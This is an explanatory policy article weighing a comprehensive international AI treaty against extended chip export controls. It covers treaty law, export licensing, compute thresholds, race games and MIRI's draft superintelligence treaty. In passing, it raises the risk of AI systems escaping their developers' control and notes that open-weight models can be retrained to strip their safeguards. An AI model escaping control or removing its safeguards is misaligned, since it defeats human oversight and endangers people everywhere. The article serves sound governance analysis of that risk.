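# A comprehensive international AI treaty or extended export controls: which is feasible

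## What an AI treaty is and what export controls are

A comprehensive AI treaty would be a single binding agreement, open to all or most states, with rules for developing and using advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and a body to oversee the rules. Export controls are national laws that require a company to get a licence before it sends listed goods, software or technology to certain countries, users or uses. Governments have used treaties and export controls for decades to contain nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and since about 2022 officials and researchers have argued over which suits AI. The dangers they discuss include help with building weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and systems that malfunction or escape their developers' control.

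No comprehensive AI treaty exists. Export controls on AI chips do, and much of the debate starts from that difference.

### Treaties, declarations and supplier groups

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a convention, a protocol or a charter can be one. The decisive test, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, is whether the parties meant to create legal rights and duties. By this test, the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, but the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment is not, because the states behind it wanted only to announce aspirations.

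A treaty becomes binding in stages, and one AI agreement is partway through them. In 2019 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, began work on a convention about AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU and eleven non-member countries, including the United States and Japan, also took part in the negotiations (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, which formally settled its text.

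Ten governments and organisations signed the treaty in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Because the treaty requires ratification, signing it does not yet bind a state to its rules. In the meantime, a signatory must not act so as to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. A state consents to be bound when it later ratifies the treaty. The interval gives its government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty will need.

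Even then, the rules may not take effect immediately, because many treaties enter into force only after a set number of ratifications, and some require certain kinds of state to be among them. The AI convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, followed by a three-month waiting period. In late October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, which Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May of that year. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so seven years after work on the convention began, it still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from members, before it could enter into force.

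Once a treaty is in force, its parties must carry it out in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. When joining, a state may narrow its obligations through reservations, which are statements that exclude or alter particular provisions, provided the treaty allows them and they do not undercut its purpose. A treaty does not bind outside states without their consent, so if every country but one joined an AI treaty, that country would remain legally free to do what the others had given up.

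Parties can also leave a treaty, usually on terms set by the treaty itself. If it has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention permits withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and requires at least twelve months' notice.

A political declaration is a text that governments endorse without taking on legal obligations. The Final Act of the Helsinki conference on European security is the standard example in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. According to the US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, such texts can carry real moral or political weight. They are also quick to conclude, and the United States government's *Non-Legally Binding Exchanges and Instruments*, a submission to the UN's International Law Commission, lists flexibility and light procedural requirements as their main advantages.

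Most international agreements on AI have taken this form. In February 2023 more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" on responsible military AI in The Hague, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. At the same meeting, the United States proposed its own declaration, with guidelines that included making military AI systems auditable. By 1 November, 32 states had endorsed the US declaration, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023).

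A supplier regime is an informal group of exporting states that agree on common lists of what to control. The Australia Group covers materials and equipment useful in chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use items. The members sign no treaty, and each applies the lists through its own law. They coordinate so that a buyer refused by one country cannot place the same order in another with looser controls. Like a declaration, a supplier regime is not legally binding, but it works in practice as export control because exporters can be taken to court under the national laws that apply it.

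### How an export licence works

Export controls outside the arms trade mostly concern dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Chlorine disinfects water and was a weapon in the First World War. A rocket that places a satellite in orbit shares most of its engineering with a ballistic missile. The category is loosely defined, and governments disagree about whether AI belongs in it. *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, notes that the 2023 US executive order on AI (revoked in January 2025) used the term "dual-use" for powerful general-purpose models, while the EU's AI Act does not.

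The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers US export controls on AI chips; Germany, Britain and Japan have counterpart agencies. Suppose an American manufacturer has an order for 2,000 AI chips from a company that runs data centers abroad. The manufacturer first compares the chip's technical characteristics with the entries on the government's control list. If the chip matches an entry, the manufacturer then checks the destination, because the same chip may go freely to one country, need a licence for another and have no realistic chance of approval for a third.

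Next, the manufacturer checks the user. Governments publish lists of companies and people who face extra restrictions, and a listing can trigger a licence requirement even where the item and the country would not. The manufacturer has to check the brokers and shippers as well as the buyer. Finally, it checks the use. The buyer normally signs a statement of what the chips are for and promises not to pass them on. A catch-all control, which requires a licence for an item that isn't on any control list because of its expected use or user, may also apply.

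If the answers mean a licence is required, the manufacturer applies for one, giving the quantity, the value, the route and everyone who will handle the goods. Officials weigh the application against published policy and confidential criteria and intelligence. They may refuse, but if they approve it, the licence usually has conditions, such as keeping records, reporting shipments and submitting to audits.

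The legal duties and penalties in this process fall mainly on the exporter. In July 2026 the British tax authority announced its largest ever settlement for export-control breaches, £6.4 million from Airbus, over transfers of parts for a military transport aircraft. The foreign buyer makes promises, and the exporting government can refuse the next licence if the buyer breaks them. The procedure does not limit what American companies do with the same chips at home. A treaty could limit both the exporting and importing countries, which is one reason the two instruments are less interchangeable than they seem.

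### The parts of AI that a rule can take hold of

In *International law and advanced AI*, Baker (2024) identifies three things that binding rules might cover: particular uses of AI, the development of AI systems, and the industrial inputs to that development. A ban on using AI in some weapon would cover a use, and a duty to test a model before release would cover development. Export controls on chips cover the inputs.

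Chips are the most tangible of these inputs. Developers train advanced models on thousands of specialised chips, which supply the computing power usually called "compute". According to Baker, chips are suitable for control because officials can count, track and withhold them. Only a few firms in a few countries can make the best ones. The other two ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are information, which is easy to copy and send.

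Data centers are buildings that house the chips and the networking equipment that lets thousands of them work on one problem. The largest are hard to hide because they are expensive and use a lot of electricity. Size matters when designing a rule, because small clusters are common. The Centre for Future Generations mentions several American universities with 100 to 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for academic research, and few people would call those a security problem.

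A training run is the computation that produces a model. Its size is usually given in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Take a cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. In 100 days (8.64 million seconds) it could perform at most

10,000 × 10^15 × 8,640,000 ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The real figure would be well below this, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. FLOP here is a total, like kilometres travelled, while the speed of a chip is a rate, like kilometres per hour. Writers sometimes use nearly the same abbreviation for both. A compute threshold is an amount above which a rule applies to a training run or a data center, which lets regulators exempt small ones.

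A training run produces a set of model weights, the numbers that the model has learned. The weights are stored in computer files, and anyone who has the files and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training, which makes theft a serious concern. Some developers choose to release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. After release, the developer cannot recall the copies, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Existing dual-use rules are hard to apply to such releases because both the Wassenaar lists and the EU's regulation exclude software that is generally available to the public.

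Finally, a person can use AI over the internet without possessing any of these things. A developer can rent computing from a cloud provider, as OpenAI did from Microsoft to train its models, and a customer can send questions to a finished model through a website or a programming interface. The user may be in one country and the chips in another. Export control law developed around shipments, so it is hard to apply to users who get much of the benefit of chips and weights without receiving either.

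### How the two routes came to be compared

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips, machines for making them and specialised software for designing them. Later versions of the rules covered more countries, partly to stop chips from reaching China through third parties. Japan and the Netherlands, the other main suppliers of advanced chip-making equipment, added restrictions in 2023, and China responded with controls on some raw materials. The motive was rivalry more than AI safety. Baker describes the American aims as limiting China's ability to acquire chips for advanced AI and preserving the US technological lead. But the rules also showed people worried about AI's wider dangers that a government could restrict the supply of compute.

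The idea of an AI treaty gained support in 2023, after ChatGPT drew heads of government's attention to AI. The most popular model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar body for the most powerful AI systems. In July, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, raised the possibility of a new global body to address AI's risks to peace and security. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, called for a treaty to set up an AI safety agency, and Pope Francis called for a binding treaty. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit, which produced the Bletchley Declaration, a political text.

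Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear experience. Advocates of a treaty could cite the IAEA, and advocates of supply controls could cite the restrictions on uranium and plutonium. One proposal that Hatz reviews, "Chips for Peace" from 2024, combined the two approaches. Participating states would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and jointly keep essential inputs from states that stayed out.

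The first binding AI convention, the Council of Europe's, also dates from 2024 but addresses different concerns. It requires assessments of AI's effects on human rights, notice to people who are dealing with a machine, and a way to complain. The Council of Europe explains that parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and that it does not extend to national defence or to most research and development. Those exclusions cover almost everything that the advocates of an IAEA for AI had in mind.

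In July 2024 Baker complained that calls for binding rules were abstract, with no detailed account of what a regime would control. In 2025, researchers outside government published draft treaties written out article by article. These drafts gave a more concrete basis for comparing a treaty with chip controls, and for deciding whether governments that want to limit the dangers of advanced AI should negotiate one broad treaty or extend the controls they already have.

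One simple answer is that a treaty is out of reach and export controls on chips are the realistic substitute. The United States and China have long resisted international rules that touch their national security. Negotiations on this scale are also slow (the IAEA's statute took more than ten years from the first UN discussions), whereas one government can change its export rules alone and a few allies can follow.

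Others argue that only a treaty would be enough. An AI system that goes wrong in one country can cause harm in many others, and export controls place no limit on the states that lead in AI. The controls also give the targeted countries a reason to build their own supply. Supporters of a treaty add that governments hostile to each other have signed demanding agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons, and that a serious accident could make an AI treaty possible much sooner than seems likely from today's diplomacy.

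## What it means for an agreement to be feasible

People who call an AI treaty infeasible may mean that governments would refuse to sign it, that rivals would cheat, or that it would do no good even if everyone complied. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. Whether an agreement is feasible depends on six questions: whether states would sign it, whether it would enter into force, whether anyone could check compliance, whether the other parties could punish a violation, whether it would last, and whether it would reduce the danger.

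### Passing one test and failing another

Signing a treaty is easier than bringing it into force. According to the economist Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, had 84 signatories by January 2000 but only 22 parties, and it was not yet in force. The Council of Europe's AI convention has also been signed but is not yet in force.

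The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force, but it contains no way to check compliance. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) explains that its signatories thought verification was impossible but signed anyway, because cheating would not have been a critical threat to them. The Soviet Union and others then flagrantly violated the convention.

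With the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, the difficulty was punishment. American sugar quotas and European oilseed subsidies were hardly secret, but either side in a dispute could veto the ruling. Before the World Trade Organization replaced this system, GATT members had used sanctions once in the treaty's whole history, according to Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*

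The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did better on both counts. The United States and the Soviet Union could monitor each other by satellite, and either could respond to a violation by building its own missile defences. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the United States nevertheless withdrew once missile defence began to look workable.

States can also follow the wording of an agreement and still cause the harm it was meant to prevent. In 1899 states banned projectiles filled with poison gas. Germany later released its gas from canisters, which the ban did not mention (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*).

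Restraint sometimes works without a formal agreement. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union held back from anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs under a tacit understanding.

### The case for export controls, premise by premise

*Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes what it describes as a widespread belief that international AI treaties are impossible. People who hold that belief and favour export controls usually reason roughly like this:

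1. A useful treaty needs the leading AI states, above all the United States and China.
2. Their interests diverge, so they will not agree to limits.
3. Even if they agreed, nobody could check compliance.
4. Export controls already exist and need no rival's consent.
5. So export controls are the better route.

The evidence for premise 1 is how chips, developers and models are distributed among countries. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of one treaty plan, assumes the premise and holds that the success of any global regime depends on a deal with China. A regime without such a deal would resemble the treaties banning land mines and cluster munitions, which have many members but not the major military powers. The premise is weaker for dangers that a smaller group of countries could reduce by itself.

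Premise 2 depends on what governments have said and signed, and on what they believe about the technology. Two states that want opposite outcomes from an AI race can still both want to avoid an accident.

Premise 3 is largely a technical question, and the answer depends on the rule. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, consider inspections of military software a weak option because a state could update the software as soon as the inspectors leave. They are more hopeful about specialised chips and large computing facilities, which are physical. Limits on chips may therefore be verifiable even if limits on algorithms are not.

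Premise 4 is true, with qualifications. The United States could impose its 2022 chip rules alone because the world's chip industry depended on American equipment and design software. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubted that this leverage would hold as others developed substitutes. Controls also need the cooperation of allies who make the same goods. Lamberth and Scharre expected in 2023 that the controls, if successful, would lock China out of the most advanced AI capabilities. Evidence since then on smuggling, Chinese chip production and the quality of Chinese models bears on that forecast.

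Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Premises 1 to 3 are that a treaty would fail because states wouldn't sign it and compliance couldn't be checked. Premise 4 is that export controls have already been adopted. The argument also needs a premise that export controls reduce the danger enough to be worth choosing and don't ruin the prospects for something better. Most of the serious disagreement is about this missing premise.

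### A race between two states

Premise 2 can be made more exact with a small game. States A and B each choose whether to race towards the most advanced AI or to restrain themselves. The numbers are purely illustrative. Winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 0. Racing costs 2. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. A state that races alone wins for certain and gets 8. If both hold back, they share the benefits of slower progress and get 5 each. A's payoff comes first:

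| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 5 by holding back. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 3 each, though both would have preferred the 5 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoners' dilemma, and a promise to hold back does not solve it, because each state gains by breaking the promise.

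An agreement is less feasible when a state is confident of winning the race. A state that expects to win with 80% probability values the race at 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, which is more than the 5 it would get from mutual restraint, so it would refuse the treaty even if it were certain that its rival would comply. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly argue, without numbers, that states accept limits more readily while they are unsure who is ahead.

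Now suppose both governments come to believe that winning is itself dangerous. Any completed race, whoever wins it, carries a 20% chance of a disaster that would cost each state 30. That takes an expected 6 from both of them whenever anyone races:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 5, 5 | −6, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −6 | −3, −3 |

If B holds back, A now does best by holding back too, with a payoff of 5 rather than 2. Mutual restraint has become stable because neither state gains by abandoning it. With these payoffs, this happens once the expected harm exceeds 3, which means a chance of disaster above 10%.

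Racing is also stable. If A expects B to race, A does better by racing too (−3 against −6), because it faces the disaster either way and racing at least gives it a chance at the prize. Barrett calls this kind of situation a coordination game, in which each party wants to do what the others are doing and the good outcome can last without an enforcer. Each state mainly needs assurance that the other will not race.

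But both governments must believe in the danger. If B thinks the risk is exaggerated, it will still act on the first table and race, and A's best reply is to race too. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* sets out a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that is meant to deal with this problem. States would agree in advance to pause AI if their AI safety institutes determined that the risks had become unacceptable.

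A game with two players and two choices is a drastic simplification. Barrett warns of a "huge qualitative difference" between prisoners' dilemmas with two players and those with three, and real governments can choose partial restraint. The simple game is probably less misleading for AI than for climate change, because fewer states can compete at the frontier of AI development.

### When cheating does not pay

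Where racing is still tempting, an agreement has to change the payoffs. Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating, *p* the chance that the others detect it, and *F* the penalty they then impose. Cheating does not pay if

*p* × *F* > *G*.

In the first table, a state that breaks mutual restraint gains 8 − 5 = 3. To deter it, the penalty must exceed 6 if the others would catch it half the time, and 30 if they would catch it one time in ten. Good monitoring and heavy penalties can therefore substitute for each other, up to a point. In the second table, cheating lowers the cheater's payoff from 5 to 2, so there is no gain for a penalty to offset. A shared belief in the danger removes much of the need for penalties.

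The formula assumes that a cheater keeps its gain even when caught. If the others can detect the violation early enough to undo it, a smaller penalty is enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore ask how long it takes to discover a secret project, how long the project needs to succeed, and whether the other states could disrupt it in between. In the worst case for AI, a project gives its owner a decisive advantage before anyone notices, and by then nobody may be able to impose *F*.

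Downs and colleagues add that, to deter cheating, the penalty has to match the cheater's gain. The harm done to the victim matters for fairness but not for deterrence. Their oil tanker example shows how changing a rule can make cheating easier to detect and the punishment heavier. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, with little success. Negotiators then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can look for in port. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fines. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space.

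A more speculative idea is to make some violations harder to commit. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Other states would still need a way to confirm that the agents worked as promised.

### Demanding terms or many members

The more a treaty requires of its members, the more each could gain by cheating, and the heavier the penalties must be to deter it.

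Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100%, and if one cheats, the other suspends cooperation for a number of periods. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a punishment of two periods to deter cheating. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

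Some scholars had found that states mostly comply with treaties, with little enforcement, and recommended technical help and better procedures over sanctions. Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but disputed that this made enforcement unimportant, because governments tend to choose treaties they can keep without much effort. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, for instance, froze land-based missile launchers at about their existing number and let the number of missiles on submarines grow.

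Some deep agreements had no enforcement provisions, including the treaties that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals at the end of the Cold War. Downs and colleagues suspect that these treaties required less than they seemed to, because the Soviet political system was collapsing and its old plans no longer mattered. This may be right, but it makes their thesis hard to refute, because almost any deep treaty that succeeds can be described as one the parties wanted anyway.

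One way to make an agreement more demanding is to admit only states that are unlikely to cheat. Barrett predicted in 1994 that environmental agreements would either demand little of many states or demand much of a few, and VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* finds that climate negotiations have repeatedly confirmed his prediction. Downs and colleagues are more cautious, saying "We do not know" whether states must choose between a demanding agreement and a large membership.

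The trade-off between a treaty's depth and its participation may be weaker than it looks. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues studied more than 200 environmental treaties. They found that specific obligations discouraged states from joining, monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect, and offers of assistance encouraged states to join. They concede that the hardest problems may never produce a treaty to study, which is a serious limitation when applying their findings to AI.

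Pressure can also widen membership. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with non-members and paid poorer members to adapt. India had planned to expand its production of these chemicals, but it joined in 1992, when its potential market was shrinking and the payments were on offer, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Barrett explains that once enough states have joined and restrict trade with the rest, the others prefer to join. The "Chips for Peace" proposal would do something similar with the inputs to AI, making export controls part of the agreement. But Barrett (2008) cautions in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that potent trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. A state that can make its own chips would also have less to fear from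 exclusion.

### When arms control has succeeded

Game theory doesn't show how often real governments restrain themselves over weapons. Scharre and Lamberth reviewed historical cases, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties, and concluded that an agreement succeeds only if it is both desirable and feasible.

How desirable an arms control agreement is depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its horribleness, which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians and destabilising effects. Military value counts most. States have largely given up chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals even though nuclear weapons are more horrible.

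For an agreement to be feasible in the narrower sense, states must know what it forbids, be able to comply, and have some way to see whether others are complying, and the number of necessary parties must be small enough. Complete bans have generally done better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Compliance can fail by accident, as it did in August 1940, when German bombers trying to hit other targets struck central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint that both sides had shown over bombing cities collapsed. The American and Soviet arms treaties had complicated rules, but they needed only two parties and applied mainly in peacetime.

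Whether an agreement was legally binding made little or no difference in these cases. States kept to informal arrangements and broke formal treaties. They usually held back because they feared that an enemy would respond in kind. This weakens the argument for treaties that rests on their legal force, but it also weakens the objection that a treaty is useless without a world court to enforce it.

AI as a whole does badly by these standards. It has great military value, it is spreading widely, and "no AI" is a much less clear rule than "no gas". Lamberth and Scharre consider a ban on all military AI unworkable but think states might prohibit particular uses. Limiting the training of the largest models looks more promising, since few organisations can afford the chips. However, better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, so a fixed limit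 on computing power becomes less effective over time.

That account concerns weapons that a state aims at others. An AI system that escaped its developers' control would also threaten the state that built it. Biological weapons are a closer precedent, because the potential harm to the user's own side reduced their military value. Governments that feared losing control of AI would have a reason for restraint that was absent in most of the historical cases.

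### Governing development or governing spread

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort the options by who enforces the rules and at what stage the rules apply. Their scheme, simplified, has nine forms of governance:

| Stage | Professions and firms | States | International bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Development** | Professional limits on research, as for recombinant DNA in 1975 | Caps on technology that states enforce themselves | Verification by an agency, on the model of the IAEA |
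| **Spread** | Norms about what to publish | Non-proliferation, including export controls | A monopoly held by one international organisation |
| **Use** | Voluntary good practice | National standards, such as the EU's AI Act | International regulation, as in trade |

This scheme puts the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the same category as export controls because both are meant to stop a technology from spreading. A treaty and export controls are therefore not opposites, and the more basic choice is between limiting who gets advanced AI and limiting what the leaders in AI may themselves develop.

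For military technology, they judge that only four arrangements might work: non-proliferation combined with norms of use, intrusive monitoring of development everywhere, an international monopoly, and domination by whoever gets furthest ahead. Non-proliferation has the best historical record. It suits powerful states because it preserves their lead, and it requires less intrusive inspection. By contrast, they find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology without having a substitute for it. For example, the major powers had nuclear weapons when they gave up biological ones.

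That is a serious obstacle for a comprehensive treaty, but with so few relevant technologies, it is weak evidence for a prediction. Non-proliferation is enough if the leaders' incentive to take risks fades as the technology matures, much as an extra warhead mattered less once both superpowers could survive a first strike and retaliate. If each advance in AI instead tempts the leaders to take new risks, keeping others out only reduces the number of actors taking them. Emery-Xu and colleagues decline to say which arrangement is most feasible.

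### Whether a bad treaty is worse than none

A failed treaty could waste effort, and McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, an article for the law and security site Lawfare, that it could also do harm. In the worst case, they write, a badly made agreement would undermine the peace, security or prosperity it was meant to advance.

Opponents of a treaty argue that people disagree about what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, even within one country, and that a global definition might restrict speech that the US Constitution protects. They say monitoring would require deep access to models, data and code, which competing states and companies would refuse. They also expect governments to cheat when their security is at stake, and conclude that a treaty would constrain the United States while authoritarian rivals caught up with it or overtook it.

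The objection about definitions applies to a treaty that requires AI to be "safe" without saying what that means. But a treaty could regulate something easier to define. Lamberth and Scharre point out that Cold War agreements limited whole classes of missile because checking which missiles carried nuclear warheads would have been harder. A limit on computing power would follow the same logic and reduce the need to inspect models and code. It would be crude, restricting some harmless projects and missing some dangerous ones.

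On cheating, McBride and Thierer describe what happens when *p* × *F* is too small, but they do not show that it must always be too small. A treaty also does not oblige its members to keep restraining themselves after a rival defects. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared before the 1925 Geneva Protocol on poison gas was ratified that it would cease to bind if another country broke it. An AI treaty could have a similar clause, or could enter into force only once the main rivals had ratified it, but neither provision helps if the cheating stays hidden until the rival has won.

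The argument from American leadership depends on the winner of the race gaining from it. McBride and Thierer played down the catastrophic risks, citing research available in January 2025, when models were much weaker than they are now. If they are right about the risks, the first table applies and staying ahead is sensible, but a lead gives much less protection if winning is dangerous.

Their warning about bad design is harder to answer, and people more sympathetic to international rules share it. Emery-Xu and colleagues worry that caps on AI could keep several rivals level, each close to a breakthrough and tempted to cheat, whereas without caps one might pull so far ahead that the others give up. Monitoring can also backfire. Lamberth and Scharre imagine devices that alert inspectors whenever a military system's software changes. A routine update just before a conflict could then look like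 a violation and lead other states to abandon their own restraint.

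## What a comprehensive AI treaty would require

The fullest draft of a comprehensive AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, most with commentary. It would ban anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades.

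They concede that the political will for this does not exist. They also expect that, in practice, several agreements would divide these functions, as happened with nuclear weapons, where separate treaties set up the IAEA, restrained the spread of weapons and cut the superpowers' arsenals. For now, the draft mainly shows how many other measures a limit on AI development requires. A cap on training does little unless someone knows where the chips are, and it becomes less effective over time unless someone also restrains research.

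### The cap on training

Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so Scher and colleagues propose limiting training compute. Under Articles II and IV, parties would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. The second ban is aimed at the powerful models that companies built before the treaty, some of which anyone can download. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would face no oversight. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

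This is a severe limit. Scher and colleagues call it slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, but their own example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, took three times as much. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) puts the compute for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the cap. The EU's AI Act imposes its extra duties on developers only from 10^25 FLOP.

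To get approval for a medium-sized run, a developer would have to give the technical body supervised access to all the training code and data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector would then both have to approve the run in writing at the site. A French university planning a run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP would therefore need the consent of both the United States and China.

The draft also avoids the dispute over what "safe" AI means by treating any unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

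### From training to chips

Articles V to VII extend the treaty to hardware. They cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party would have to find every such cluster on its territory, register it and bring it into a declared facility open to inspection. Owners would keep their chips, though the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger data center and use it remotely. Parties would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

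The number 16 follows from the cap on training. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second at the low numerical precision (8 bits) that suits some AI training. If 16 of them run at half their peak speed, they perform

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second.

At this rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. Someone with the largest unregistered cluster could therefore reach the monitored range in about a week, but reaching the banned range would be impractical. A lower registration cut-off would close this gap, but Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find.

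A register of existing chips would soon be out of date, so the technical body would also track new ones from the factory to the data center. Factories it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's governing council could cap annual production to prevent a state from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty. These controls are plausible because the supply chain is narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them.

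Taiwan's status would complicate a treaty, but Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

The draft also contains its own export controls. Parties could normally sell AI chips to one another, but selling the machines that make them would require the council's unanimous consent, because a factory can supply chips for many years after its owner leaves the treaty. Sales of either to non-members would face a presumption of denial. Exporting even ordinary processors to non-members would require authorisation if they were made with a 28-nanometre process, which dates from about 2011, or a more advanced one. A treaty like this would require broader export controls, which the United States and China would apply together against non-members.

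### Limits on research

The treaty would have to restrict research because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer who kept to the 10^24 cap could match GPT-4, which took 20 times as much compute, after about 2.7 years (3^2.7 ≈ 20). Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven on its own.

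Without limits on research, the treaty's numerical thresholds would have to keep falling. The 16-chip threshold would drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Regulators would soon have to inspect home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it is possible.

Article VIII would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. Parties could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

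Enforcing this means keeping track of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and suggest interviewing researchers and monitoring where they work. They admit that a handful of people pursuing a different approach on ordinary computers might escape notice. Restricting research also raises a legal problem. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional. Extending that rule to a commercial science as large as AI would surely bring a test case.

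Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but their argument that a lasting cap requires them is hard to reject. A treaty without such restrictions might still delay AI development by a few years, which could be worthwhile, but it would not achieve the indefinite halt they want.

### Two governments in charge

The draft places authority in an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can tighten a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The council can also amend the treaty without a vote of the other parties, who can only submit recommendations.

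Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Other governments would have to accept obligations that the United States and China could rewrite. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to join anyway, because of American and Chinese influence and because members would keep access to chips.

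As drafted, the consensus rule would also let China and the United States each block challenge inspections on its own territory, because these short-notice visits to suspected sites need the council's approval. Each could also block a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. If either did so, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services and on Article XII, which permits members to act against a violator, with military force as a last resort.

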